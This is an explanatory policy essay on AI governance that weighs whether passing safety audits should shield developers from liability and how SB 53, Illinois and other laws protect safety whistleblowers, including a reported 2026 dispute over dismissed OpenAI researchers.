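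### Should passing an audit limit liability?

Some supporters of private verification want to reward developers that pass with legal protection. In 2025, Dean Ball proposed protecting developers certified by a private body from claims over their customers' misuse. California's SB 813, as introduced that year, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

Developers would know before release what the law expected, and a jury could not decide years later that they should have run some other test. Voluntary audits would become worth paying for, so companies that might otherwise resist outside auditors would hire them. A developer might also record its doubts more honestly if it didn't expect a plaintiff's lawyer to use them in court.

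Opponents reply that protection removes the reason to do better than the audit requires. Suppose $10 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.2%. The expected saving is 0.3% of $5 billion, or $15 million. A developer that had to pay for the accident would therefore run the tests, but one with a certificate and full protection would have no financial reason to. Developers would also look harder for a lenient auditor if a certificate could save them billions, and victims would bear the cost of any mistake.

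Even under full liability, a company can pay only what it has. If the developer in this example could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, it would expect to save $6 million by running the tests, less than the tests cost.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law. It had refused similar protection in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) for a device that reached the market by a quicker route. The full review took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average and the quicker one about 20. The Court based both decisions on the wording of the statute and on what each review decided, but they fit the sensible principle that protection should depend on how closely somebody examined the product's safety.

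By that standard, passing an Illinois audit should not limit liability much, because the audit only checks compliance. An adequacy assessment would be a better basis for protection, if assessors could do it reliably. The safest form of protection would be a presumption that the developer was careful, limited to the hazards and model version the assessor examined. An injured person could defeat that presumption by showing that the developer withheld results or changed the model afterwards.

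### Staff who speak up

Employees often know about a skipped test long before an auditor or attorney general does. SB 53 protects safety staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose information to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

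Illinois adopted similar whistleblower protections, including an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates to the person who used it. New York's RAISE Act has none, as DLA Piper notes, although the state's general whistleblower law may help. The EU's whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These protections are narrow. An engineer on a product team who noticed that colleagues had cut a test short might fall outside SB 53's definition and have to rely on California's general employment law. An outside evaluator such as METR also isn't on SB 53's list of who may receive a protected disclosure.

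That omission mattered in the dispute over Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns and says an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

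Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets such as model weights and unfixed security holes, and an employee can mishandle them while helping a legitimate inquiry. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished the researchers for being careless with secrets or for being candid with METR without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. A court might have to decide, but the researchers could lose under SB 53 even if their account is right, because the Act doesn't clearly protect what they told METR.

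A legislature could close that gap by adding accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients and providing a secure channel for sensitive material. Developers could still discipline staff who sent secrets by an unsafe route. The change would matter most in Illinois, where from 2028 auditors will depend on employees to tell them which records to request.
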